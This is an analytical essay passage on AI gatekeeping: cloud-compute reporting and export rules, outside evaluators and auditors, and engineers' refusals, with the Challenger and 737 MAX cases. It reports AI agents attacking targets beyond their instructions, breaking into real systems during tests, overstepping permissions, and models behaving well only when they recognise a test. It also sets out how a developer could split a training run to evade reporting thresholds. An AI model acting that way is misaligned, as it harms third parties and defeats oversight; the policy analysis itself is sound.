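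But Heim and colleagues think that, without reading a customer's code or data, a provider can't currently find out what data a model is learning from, check whether the developer ran a particular safety test, or shut down one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work alone. They hope confidential computing will change that, though they expect it to need more research and development. A chip with this feature runs a program in a sealed area and signs a statement of which program it ran, so a developer could prove that it had run a required test without showing anyone the model.

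### Splitting a training run

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. Assume that a chip completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. It then needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At $2 per chip per hour, the rent would be about $140 million. A developer that wanted to hide the run could split it among several providers, much as money launderers split a deposit to stay below the reporting limit.

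| How the developer divides the run | Chips at each provider | Days at each provider | Operations each provider counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 32,000 | 90 | 10^26 |
| Three providers at once | 10,700 | 90 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Three providers in turn | 32,000 | 30 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Ten providers at once | 3,200 | 90 | 10^25 |

If providers had to report only customers that reached 10^26 operations, they would miss every split training run. If they also had to report anyone renting 10,000 or more connected chips, they would catch both three-way splits but not the ten-way split. With a lower chip limit, they would catch that one too, but they would also report a larger number of honest customers.

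Training with several providers at once is slower, because the chips must keep exchanging results and the links between sites are slower than the cables inside one building. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, but over its own fast network. If the chips at three competing providers spent a fifth of their time waiting for one another, the run would need 40,000 chips and cost an extra $35 million. Using the providers one after another costs very little, because the developer can save the half-trained model and copy it to the next provider. A 10-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send on a 10-gigabit line.

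A regulator that collected the figures from every provider could add them up, as the DEA could have added up a pharmacy's orders from several distributors. But the regulator would have to know that the three accounts belonged to one developer, which might have rented through shell companies. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to investigate who ultimately owns their largest customers, as banks do with risky clients. Providers could afford this because very few customers rent chips on this scale.

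### What a training threshold misses

A developer can also make a model much more capable after the main training run. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as further training on selected examples or giving the model tools, improved performance on the relevant task by the same amount as using five times the training computation. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original run. A developer could therefore train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and bring it up to the level of a 10^26 model on some tasks using about 64 chips for another 90 days. California's 2025 law on frontier developers counts later training towards its 10^26 threshold, but in this example the later training would add less than 1% to the total.

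Some gains in capability need no training. If a model can break into a certain computer system on 1% of its attempts, a customer who runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, and will know when it has worked. The cloud provider can see that the customer is running a model and how many chips it is using, but not whether the model is answering emails or attacking a bank.

Training has also become harder to recognise from the outside. Developers now do much of it by having a model produce many answers and adjusting the model according to how good they are. Producing the answers looks much like ordinary use, so software that learned to recognise training runs from 2024 may misclassify this work. The chip-hours billed still give a reliable upper limit on how much training the customer could have done.

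### From customer checks to export controls

American officials first asked cloud companies to identify their customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers. An executive order in January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to write rules for these identity checks, and President Biden's 2023 order extended the effort to AI. In January 2024 the department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted the proposal to cover domestic customers too. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

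California came closest to regulating the training of American models in this way. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required the operators of large computing clusters to check any customer who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down what that customer was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law that California passed in 2025 left out these requirements for cloud companies.

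Congress was more concerned about China. Export rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented them to Chinese customers. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026, would let the department control such rentals. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), it would cover foreign users who knew, or were negligent in not knowing, that they were using a controlled item remotely. IAPS's research brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

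A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. That might reassure providers that worry about breaching a customer's confidentiality, but it would do little to make a provider report a customer it wanted to keep.

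### The duty in force since November 2026

The Commerce Department acted without waiting for the Senate. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts renting them to such companies on that scale. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one.

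The limit is low, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The rule also makes it harder to split up a run. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to everything that restricted companies use at one data centre, so renting through several Chinese subsidiaries doesn't help. The rule also counts data centres together if they share work "as a unified whole". To stay under the limit, a Chinese developer would have to spread the 32,000-chip run over at least 43 separate sites, and connecting them to train one model might make them count as one.

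The rule also deals with suppliers who avoid asking questions. The exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a data centre's failure or refusal to provide this information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. WilmerHale reads the rule more strictly, as creating a presumption that the exporter knows of a violation. Under either reading, a supplier gains nothing by failing to ask, whereas auditors could benefit from not asking under the duties placed on them.

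It is uncertain whether the rule will survive a court challenge. The department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bill's Senate sponsors thought so too, and Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that the department had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. The department now maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal under a 2023 rule, and it invites companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The remote access bill was not among the three she named.

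As a safety measure, the rule covers very little. Whether it applies depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and officials judge how dangerous the training is case by case when they review licence applications. An American or French company planning a reckless training run can rent as many chips as it can pay for.

### Refusing a customer you partly own

Most American frontier developers are business partners of the cloud companies that would have to refuse them. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If a refusal cut the value of that stake by just 1%, Microsoft would lose $1.35 billion, nearly ten times the total rent for the training run in the example.

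A provider in this position is unlikely to decide that a partner's training run is too dangerous, but it could still report how many chips the partner had used. If it had to file these reports, much as banks have to report large cash transactions, it would have little to decide and its partner would have little reason to blame it. The regulator would have to decide what to do about the run. A developer that wanted to hide a run would need its provider to falsify records that many employees see and that have to match the bill.

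Compute providers have also refused customers they had no stake in. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, many of them in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people, though the company acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own machines. In September, after a new review, Microsoft switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

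Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data. The evidence came from its own business records, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. This supports Heim and colleagues' view that a provider can learn a good deal from records it already has. But Microsoft had those records all along and looked at them closely only after journalists told it what to look for.

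The refusal probably did not end the surveillance. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Recordings are easy to move, and many companies rent out storage. Cutting off a developer in the middle of a 32,000-chip training run would be more disruptive, because few companies have that many chips free at short notice. But the developer would keep its half-trained model and could resume training when it found a new supplier.

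NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will also stop selling to compute providers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Nvidia's test resembles one in the older export rule but is much looser than the new rule. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could pass Nvidia's test while renting 40,000 of them to Chinese companies, more than 50 times the new limit. The same article describes an American allegation that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and reports that Moonshot also sought access through data centres in Europe. If that is right, controls that covered only Asia would have moved the business without stopping it, which helps to explain why the new rule applies worldwide.

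### Privacy and competition

Some customers may not want their cloud provider to work for the police. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal concerns a small number of large companies, whereas privacy law mainly protects individuals. Providers would keep most records private and hand them over only when the law required it. This answers the concern better for small customers than for large ones, because a frontier developer's chip use is commercially sensitive. A sudden rise can reveal that a new model is coming, and Heim and colleagues accept that detailed measurements of the chips might expose something about the customer's data.

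Foreign governments may object more strongly. A European ministry that uses Amazon's servers might not want American officials to receive reports on its work, and Heim and colleagues concede that oversight could make it harder for American providers to win such customers. They suggest common privacy standards and an international agreement. An agreement would also keep developers from moving to countries with laxer rules, but it would take years to reach, and China would have little reason to join an American system built partly to restrict it.

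The competition objection is that some cloud companies would be inspecting their rivals and could learn their plans. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in 2024. Heim and colleagues expected their proposal to have a limited effect on competition because it would apply only to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more on a single job. A law could reduce the risk further by having staff outside the AI business keep the records, much as the opioid settlement took decisions about suspicious orders away from sales staff. It could also let customers appeal quickly to the regulator if a provider cut them off.

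Small providers may also struggle to afford customer checks. The proposal would exempt them if they couldn't host a frontier run, but the November rule applies from about 750 chips, which a fairly small company might own. Pushing such companies out of the market would make gatekeeping easier, because the regulator would supervise fewer providers. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the general trade-off that decentralising the AI industry may make rules harder to enforce.

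Over-refusal is less of a risk with cloud providers than with online services deciding whether to delete a post. A provider that wrongly halts the 32,000-chip run loses about $1.5 million in rent a day, so it has good reason to check first. It has much less reason to check a university laboratory renting 50 chips, and would probably turn the laboratory away if the law punished it for wrongly serving customers that small.

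### How providers fare on Kraakman's conditions

Ordinary penalties deter the largest American developers from most harms short of a catastrophe, but they do little to deter a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. Cloud providers have little private incentive to refuse either kind of developer, because the people a dangerous model might harm are not their customers, and they may own part of the developer. The gaps in deterrence and the weak incentives to refuse make a strong case for a legal duty.

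Cloud providers can block large training runs more reliably than small ones. Few companies can supply 32,000 connected chips, so a developer that needs that many could not train its model if all of them refused, unless it owned data centres, as Google and Meta do. Someone who wants to modify an open model needs very few chips and can rent them almost anywhere.

A cloud provider can determine the size of a training run and, with care, the customer's identity at a reasonable cost, but not whether the run is dangerous. In Kraakman's terms, it is a bouncer, which can turn customers away, rather than a chaperone, which supervises them. It can check nationality and chip-hours, or refuse developers who lack a certificate showing that they have met their safety obligations. Somebody who had examined the developer or its model would have to issue that certificate.

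## Can outside evaluators block an AI model's release?

A cloud provider could ask developers for a safety certificate before renting them chips, but someone would first have to examine the model. The obvious candidate is an evaluator, an outside organization that tests a developer's AI model or audits its safety practices. Several evaluators already do this for frontier developers, but as of December 2026 none has the legal power to stop a release.

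A tester runs experiments on a model and tells the developer, and sometimes the public, what it found. An auditor checks and reports whether the developer followed a law or its own rules. A certifier grants or withholds an approval that the law requires. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) gives the example of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, whose refusal to give a car its inspection sticker is legally binding. A certifier can therefore stop a product by itself, while testers and auditors have to persuade others, such as the developer's managers or a regulator, to act.

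### Testers, auditors and certifiers

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own, and has examined some models for developers before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models, but British law does not require developers to give it access. Commercial testers include security firms that developers hire to attack their models, and consultancies such as ORCAA, which the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded to examine algorithms for companies, regulators and prosecutors.

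New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor audit the tools for bias, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor needs no licence, and an employer may keep using a tool that did badly, though discrimination law still applies. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not determine how many of the others were breaking it.

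The EU's notified bodies come closest to being certifiers. They are mostly private organisations that governments accredit to check products against EU rules. Under the EU AI Act, a company must declare that its high-risk AI system complies before selling it. Langenbucher explains that most companies may assess themselves, although EU lawmakers originally planned to require outside assessment more often. A company needs a notified body only for certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and only if agreed technical standards do not exist or the company has not fully followed them. In those cases, it cannot lawfully sell the system without a certificate, and the notified body can withdraw the certificate later if the system stops complying.

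Even this limited veto does not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The rules cover particular uses of AI, so a notified body that rejected a facial recognition product would not stop the release of the general-purpose model behind it.

### What happens if the evaluator objects

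Illinois was the first American state to require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must commission an independent audit every year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which requires it to publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Because the developer sets the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had complied with a lax framework.

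An auditor that finds serious failings describes them in its report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the state, and it can keep selling the model in the meantime. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Even for the smallest developer that needs an audit, $3 million is about two days' revenue. Because audits are annual, a model released just after one could be on sale for most of a year before the next.

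A bad report could still hurt a developer more than the fine. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The act also bans materially false statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, so a developer that kept claiming to comply after a damning report would face legal risk.

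From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The legislature could have given the auditor a veto by also requiring a clean audit, but it did not. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They might not have supported it if an auditor could have shut them down.

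California has concentrated on regulating the evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills, summarised by CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity. Neither bill appears to require developers to hire an evaluator, so an evaluator that objects can withhold its endorsement but cannot stop the release.

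In the EU, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations or more poses a systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they meet the act's duties for such models. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the evaluator disagrees, the European Commission can investigate, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out but is still subject to the act.

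The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

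Developers have also promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could object while there was still time to change the model. But companies can revise their promises. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

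| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | If the evaluator objects |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | the developer | the developer publishes a redacted report, and the attorney general may sue |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | the developer, if it wants one | the developer goes without an endorsement |
| EU certificate for some biometric systems, from December 2027 | usually the company selling the system | the company cannot lawfully sell it |
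| EU code of practice | the developer | the developer decides, and the Commission can intervene |
| White House accord | the developer | no legal consequence |
| Embedded evaluators | the developer | the company decides whether to act |

### The record from 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September, The Next Web reported the UK institute's finding that a pre-release version, with some safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its instructions in simulations more often than an earlier OpenAI model. The institute may have told OpenAI privately before the release, and customers were using a version with the safeguards on. But the public did not see the finding until more than three weeks after the release began, so it could not influence anyone's decision to adopt the model before then.

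Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions in internal tests. No outside body had to force the delay. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be cautious, because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. A company with more to gain from a quick release, or less fear of scandal, might have interpreted the same results differently.

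Evaluations also caused some of the year's incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation too. After its own incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks. This was a sensible precaution, but outside testers lost access to the models just as new doubts about them had arisen.

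An evaluator that carelessly connects a test to the internet should pay for the damage under ordinary negligence law, because its own carelessness helped cause the harm. Gatekeeper liability concerns an evaluator that ran a harmless test but either missed a danger or saw it and said nothing.

### Who pays, and who grants access

METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute. Unlike a commercial evaluator, both can therefore object without losing a client's fees. But neither can examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and a developer that dislikes a critical report can decline to invite the evaluator back.

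The developer also decides how much the evaluator sees. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and study the responses. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data, and is closer to a financial auditor's access to a company's books. Langenbucher cites Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. For example, if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, an evaluator that sees only its answers may conclude that it is safe. The developer can also limit testing time. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, down from months.

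Illinois gives auditors a right to all the materials they reasonably need. The developer may still require them to read the documents only on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will have trouble defending a finding that the developer disputes.

The act bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But these rules don't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. An auditor that charges $3 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five years still risks losing $12 million in later fees if it objects in the first year. Future fees were also Arthur Andersen's main incentive to keep Enron happy. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an accounting firm could audit a developer that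 also buys its consulting services.

A developer that wanted a milder evaluator would have plenty of choice. Langenbucher describes a market of established audit and law firms, specialist start-ups, and publicly accredited bodies such as notified bodies. Start-ups have little reputation to lose, and she argues that some may rationally issue overly positive certificates to win business. Established firms have reputations to protect, but they may also want to sell consulting to the same clients.

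Accreditation can exclude incompetent evaluators, but developers can still choose the most lenient one on the list. The EU makes an exception for certain biometric systems put into use by police, immigration or asylum authorities. The market regulator assesses these systems itself, so developers can't choose their evaluator. A similar rule for frontier models could have a regulator assign an evaluator to each developer and collect the fee. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its act, so it could collect auditors' fees in the same way. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose evaluators well, and a bad choice would affect every developer.

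### The case against strict liability

Liability is the traditional way to make a gatekeeper careful when its client pays it. Coffee and Partnoy proposed limited versions of strict liability for financial gatekeepers, but Langenbucher argues that even a modified version would not suit AI auditors.

She points out that accountants share settled concepts such as materiality, the test of whether an error is big enough to matter to investors. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, and programmers and lawyers have even less. AI laws are also new and vague, and auditors often have to predict how a system will behave. A court may decide years later that an auditor should have used a different test. Lawsuits and insurance would be expensive because nobody could predict how courts would rule, and nervous auditors would recommend more precautions than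 were worthwhile.

Langenbucher also counts the new firms' lack of reputational capital among the differences that make financial gatekeeping a poor model.

Her remaining objection is that the public may expect too much of an audit. An auditor might check a hiring tool only for bias against women, but customers may take its certificate to mean that the whole product is sound. The auditor usually sees only the data it needs for that narrow check, so strict liability could make it pay for harms that it had no way to find and that the developer could have prevented more cheaply.

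Langenbucher prefers to regulate evaluators before anything goes wrong. They would publish their testing standards and methods, but release only a short certificate or score for each client, to protect the client's secrets. An accreditation scheme like the one for notified bodies would check that evaluators were competent and independent. Companies would also create a group, such as a board committee on AI, to deal with the evaluator and explain its findings to directors. Audit committees play this role with accountants, but she thinks AI needs people who can translate between engineers, lawyers and managers. Few people are both independent and knowledgeable enough.

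She accepts that if evaluators published their methods, those with better methods would lose some of their advantage over rivals, and the industry might settle too early on poor methods. If evaluators of frontier models published their exact tests, developers could train models to pass them. Her proposal avoids most of this problem because it covers general methods, not individual test questions.

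### Testing the argument

The objection about vague standards seems strongest for certificates of fairness. Vague standards of care are usually a reason to prefer strict liability to negligence, but even under strict liability a court must decide whether the certificate was wrong, and it may have no agreed way to judge fairness. The objection is weaker for the catastrophic risks that the Illinois act covers. If an evaluator certified that a model could not carry out a major cyberattack and the model then carried one out, the attack would mostly settle whether the certificate was wrong.

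An evaluator's lack of reputational capital is usually an argument for liability. Kraakman's strategy is meant for gatekeepers whose private incentives are too weak, and a start-up that gains clients by being lenient fits that description. Start-ups' lack of money is a harder problem. Suppose a deeper test costs $2 million and has a 2.5% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise do $1 billion of harm. The test saves the public $25 million on average, far more than it costs. But running it would save an evaluator with only $5 million in assets an average of $125,000 in liability, so the evaluator would skip it. The test would pay for itself only if the evaluator had at least $80 million at stake.

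A legislature could require evaluators to hold that much capital, or to buy insurance from a company that would insist on the test. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to take out liability insurance, but Langenbucher notes that the act does not specify whose claims the insurance must cover. She thinks it is more likely to cover claims by the client than claims by people the product harms.

The cost of liability would matter much less to a frontier developer than to a small company. If the test misses as many flaws as it catches, an evaluator liable for up to $80 million would pay an average of $2 million in damages, on top of $2 million for the test. A certificate would then cost at least $4 million. That is about 3% of the $140 million in rent for the training run described earlier, so a frontier developer would probably pay, but a start-up selling software to sort job applications might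 have to close.

Lawmakers could deal with the public's inflated expectations by making evaluators liable only for what they said they had checked. Section 11 already limits accountants' liability in this way. An auditor whose certificate covered only a tool's bias against women would not be liable if the tool leaked applicants' personal data.

Certifiers can face claims under ordinary negligence law, as TÜV Rheinland did after the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system as a notified body. A German patient, who could not recover damages from PIP because it had gone bankrupt, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that surprise inspections or a check of PIP's invoices would have exposed the fraud.

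In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or read a manufacturer's business records, and that national law would determine whether they owed victims compensation. Germany's highest civil court then ruled that TÜV had met its obligations. French courts found TÜV negligent in its oversight of the same manufacturer, allowing thousands of women to claim compensation.

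The split supports Langenbucher's view that certifiers' liability is unpredictable when the law does not define their duties. But the EU also changed its rules to require unannounced visits, and a court can easily tell whether a visit took place. If AI evaluators published their methods, as Langenbucher proposes, courts could similarly judge negligence by asking whether the evaluators had followed those methods. Disclosure would make liability more practical, as well as offering an alternative to it. An evaluator could still escape liability by publishing an undemanding method, so the accrediting body would have to set a minimum standard.

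Her proposed committee could give an evaluator some influence without a legal veto, especially if the company's rules stopped a release until the committee had answered the evaluator's objection in writing. Meta already has a board committee on privacy and product compliance, and the six companies that signed the White House accord have also agreed to a board committee. But at some of these companies, including Anthropic, founders can outvote other shareholders, so directors who sided with the evaluator against the founders could struggle to keep their seats.

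## Can employed engineers stop their own company?

An engineer inside an AI company can see failed tests and arguments about whether to release a model, which an outside evaluator has to ask for. But an engineer who objects risks losing their livelihood, as the partner in charge of Enron's audit would have, while an evaluator risks losing one client. The company can also often give the engineer's work to a colleague.

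Employees also have less to fear from going along with misconduct, because their employers normally pay for their mistakes at work. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year, would forfeit $500,000 of shares by leaving, and would need six months to find another job. Refusing could cost her $650,000, while going along costs her nothing unless a prosecutor charges her personally. A famous researcher with rival offers gives up much less, because a new employer may replace the lost shares.

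### When a refusal blocks the work

Suppose ten engineers could do a job and the company needs four of them. The work stops only if at least seven refuse. In general, if N people can do the work and the company needs k, stopping the work takes N − k + 1 refusals. If each of the ten independently had a 70% chance of refusing, at least seven would refuse about 65% of the time. Real colleagues watch one another, which makes it more likely that all of them refuse or none do.

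The law can give an individual engineer more power by requiring a licensed engineer's approval. An American city will generally not issue a building permit for a large structure unless a licensed professional engineer has sealed the plans. If an engineer withholds the seal, the employer cannot get the permit without finding another licensed engineer to approve the plans. That engineer would also risk their licence, because the seal identifies who approved the plans.

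### Engineers who need no licence

Most American engineers never use a seal. Doctors and lawyers need a licence to practise, but according to Design World, state engineering laws contain an "industrial exemption" for in-house engineers at manufacturers and similar businesses. Many states also exempt public utilities and government staff. In 1978, long after every state had passed a licensing law, only about 30% of the country's million or so practising engineers held a licence.

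The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) counts exemptions of some kind in 53 states and territories. According to an opinion article in Machine Design, every state except Oklahoma and Arkansas has them. The counts may differ because states exempt different groups and NSPE includes partial exemptions.

NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls on states to abolish these exemptions, so that any engineer in charge of work affecting public safety would need a licence. *Industrial Exemption* (2014), from the mechanical engineers' society ASME, supports the exemption for companies with proper insurance and adequate safeguards, because they already have a strong interest in safe products. Each position suits the society's members, since NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work, while many mechanical engineers have jobs in manufacturing. Like every argument from private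 incentives, ASME's has the weakness that a company may care less about people who are not its customers.

Licensing is even rarer among software engineers. The national body that writes the licensing exams introduced a software exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. No American law requires a licensed engineer to approve an AI model.

### What the codes tell engineers to do

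NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires engineers to refuse to "complete, sign, or seal plans" that fall short of applicable engineering standards. If the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. Engineers must also notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate" if their judgment is overruled and this endangers life or property.

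Other societies use similar language. ACEC's *Professional and Ethical Conduct Guidelines* (2023) require consulting engineers to notify the client and any appropriate authority. The International Society of Automation's code, reproduced in NCEES's *U.S. Codes of Ethics* (2019), also mentions the employer.

Engineers have a duty to refuse when plans fail to meet a standard, but their duty to report depends only on the danger. An engineer working on something too new to have standards may therefore have a duty to report a danger but no clear duty to refuse. NSPE's code also forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent, unless the law or the code itself authorises the disclosure.

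Most engineering societies' codes of ethics lack the force of law, as Design World points out. A society can expel a member for ignoring its code, but it cannot reinstate an engineer who is fired for following it.

### Challenger

The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, came close to stopping the launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' sections, and the company's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings and let hot gas through. NASA expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch on 28 January 1986. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had got past some of the main seals.

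Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented their concerns to NASA by telephone. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, said he was "appalled" but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, also declined to recommend a launch. If Thiokol had kept to that position, Challenger would probably have stayed on the ground.

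Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about half an hour. According to testimony in the Presidential Commission's report on the accident, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly wrote that he became furious when Jerald Mason, the senior manager, said, "We have to make a management decision." Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

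Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that he had refused to sign the launch recommendation. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. McDonald insisted that his boss had not overruled him, because he himself had chosen not to sign. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, testified that he had not known anyone expected McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such documents. On either account, the refusal did not delay the launch, because the company had another authorised person willing to sign. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven aboard.

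The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Soot had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly could not put a number on the added risk from cold. NASA normally made contractors prove their equipment was ready to fly, but that evening Thiokol's staff felt they had to prove it was not. Lund admitted he had not noticed the change until days later. The reversal allowed the launch to go ahead, because the incomplete evidence would have been enough to stop it under the usual rule.

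McDonald and Boisjoly might have achieved more by telling someone higher up. After Kilminster read out the new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. The launch director and the two top managers of the shuttle programme later testified that they had not heard about Thiokol's objection, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. That is easier to say in hindsight, but the commission also thought that a clear statement of the engineers' doubts would probably have prevented the launch that day. McDonald had not gone to the top managers because he was sure that the officials in the room would tell them.

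The commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol therefore behaved much like an auditor afraid of losing a client, and its engineers could not make it refuse. The company reassigned McDonald after he testified. After pressure from Congress, it put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

### Boeing's in-house approvers

Some Boeing engineers had formal power to approve designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. According to AirInsight, these authorized representatives confirm that a plane's systems comply with FAA requirements. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing chose its representatives, and they reported to its managers.

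Two 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, relied on a single sensor. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

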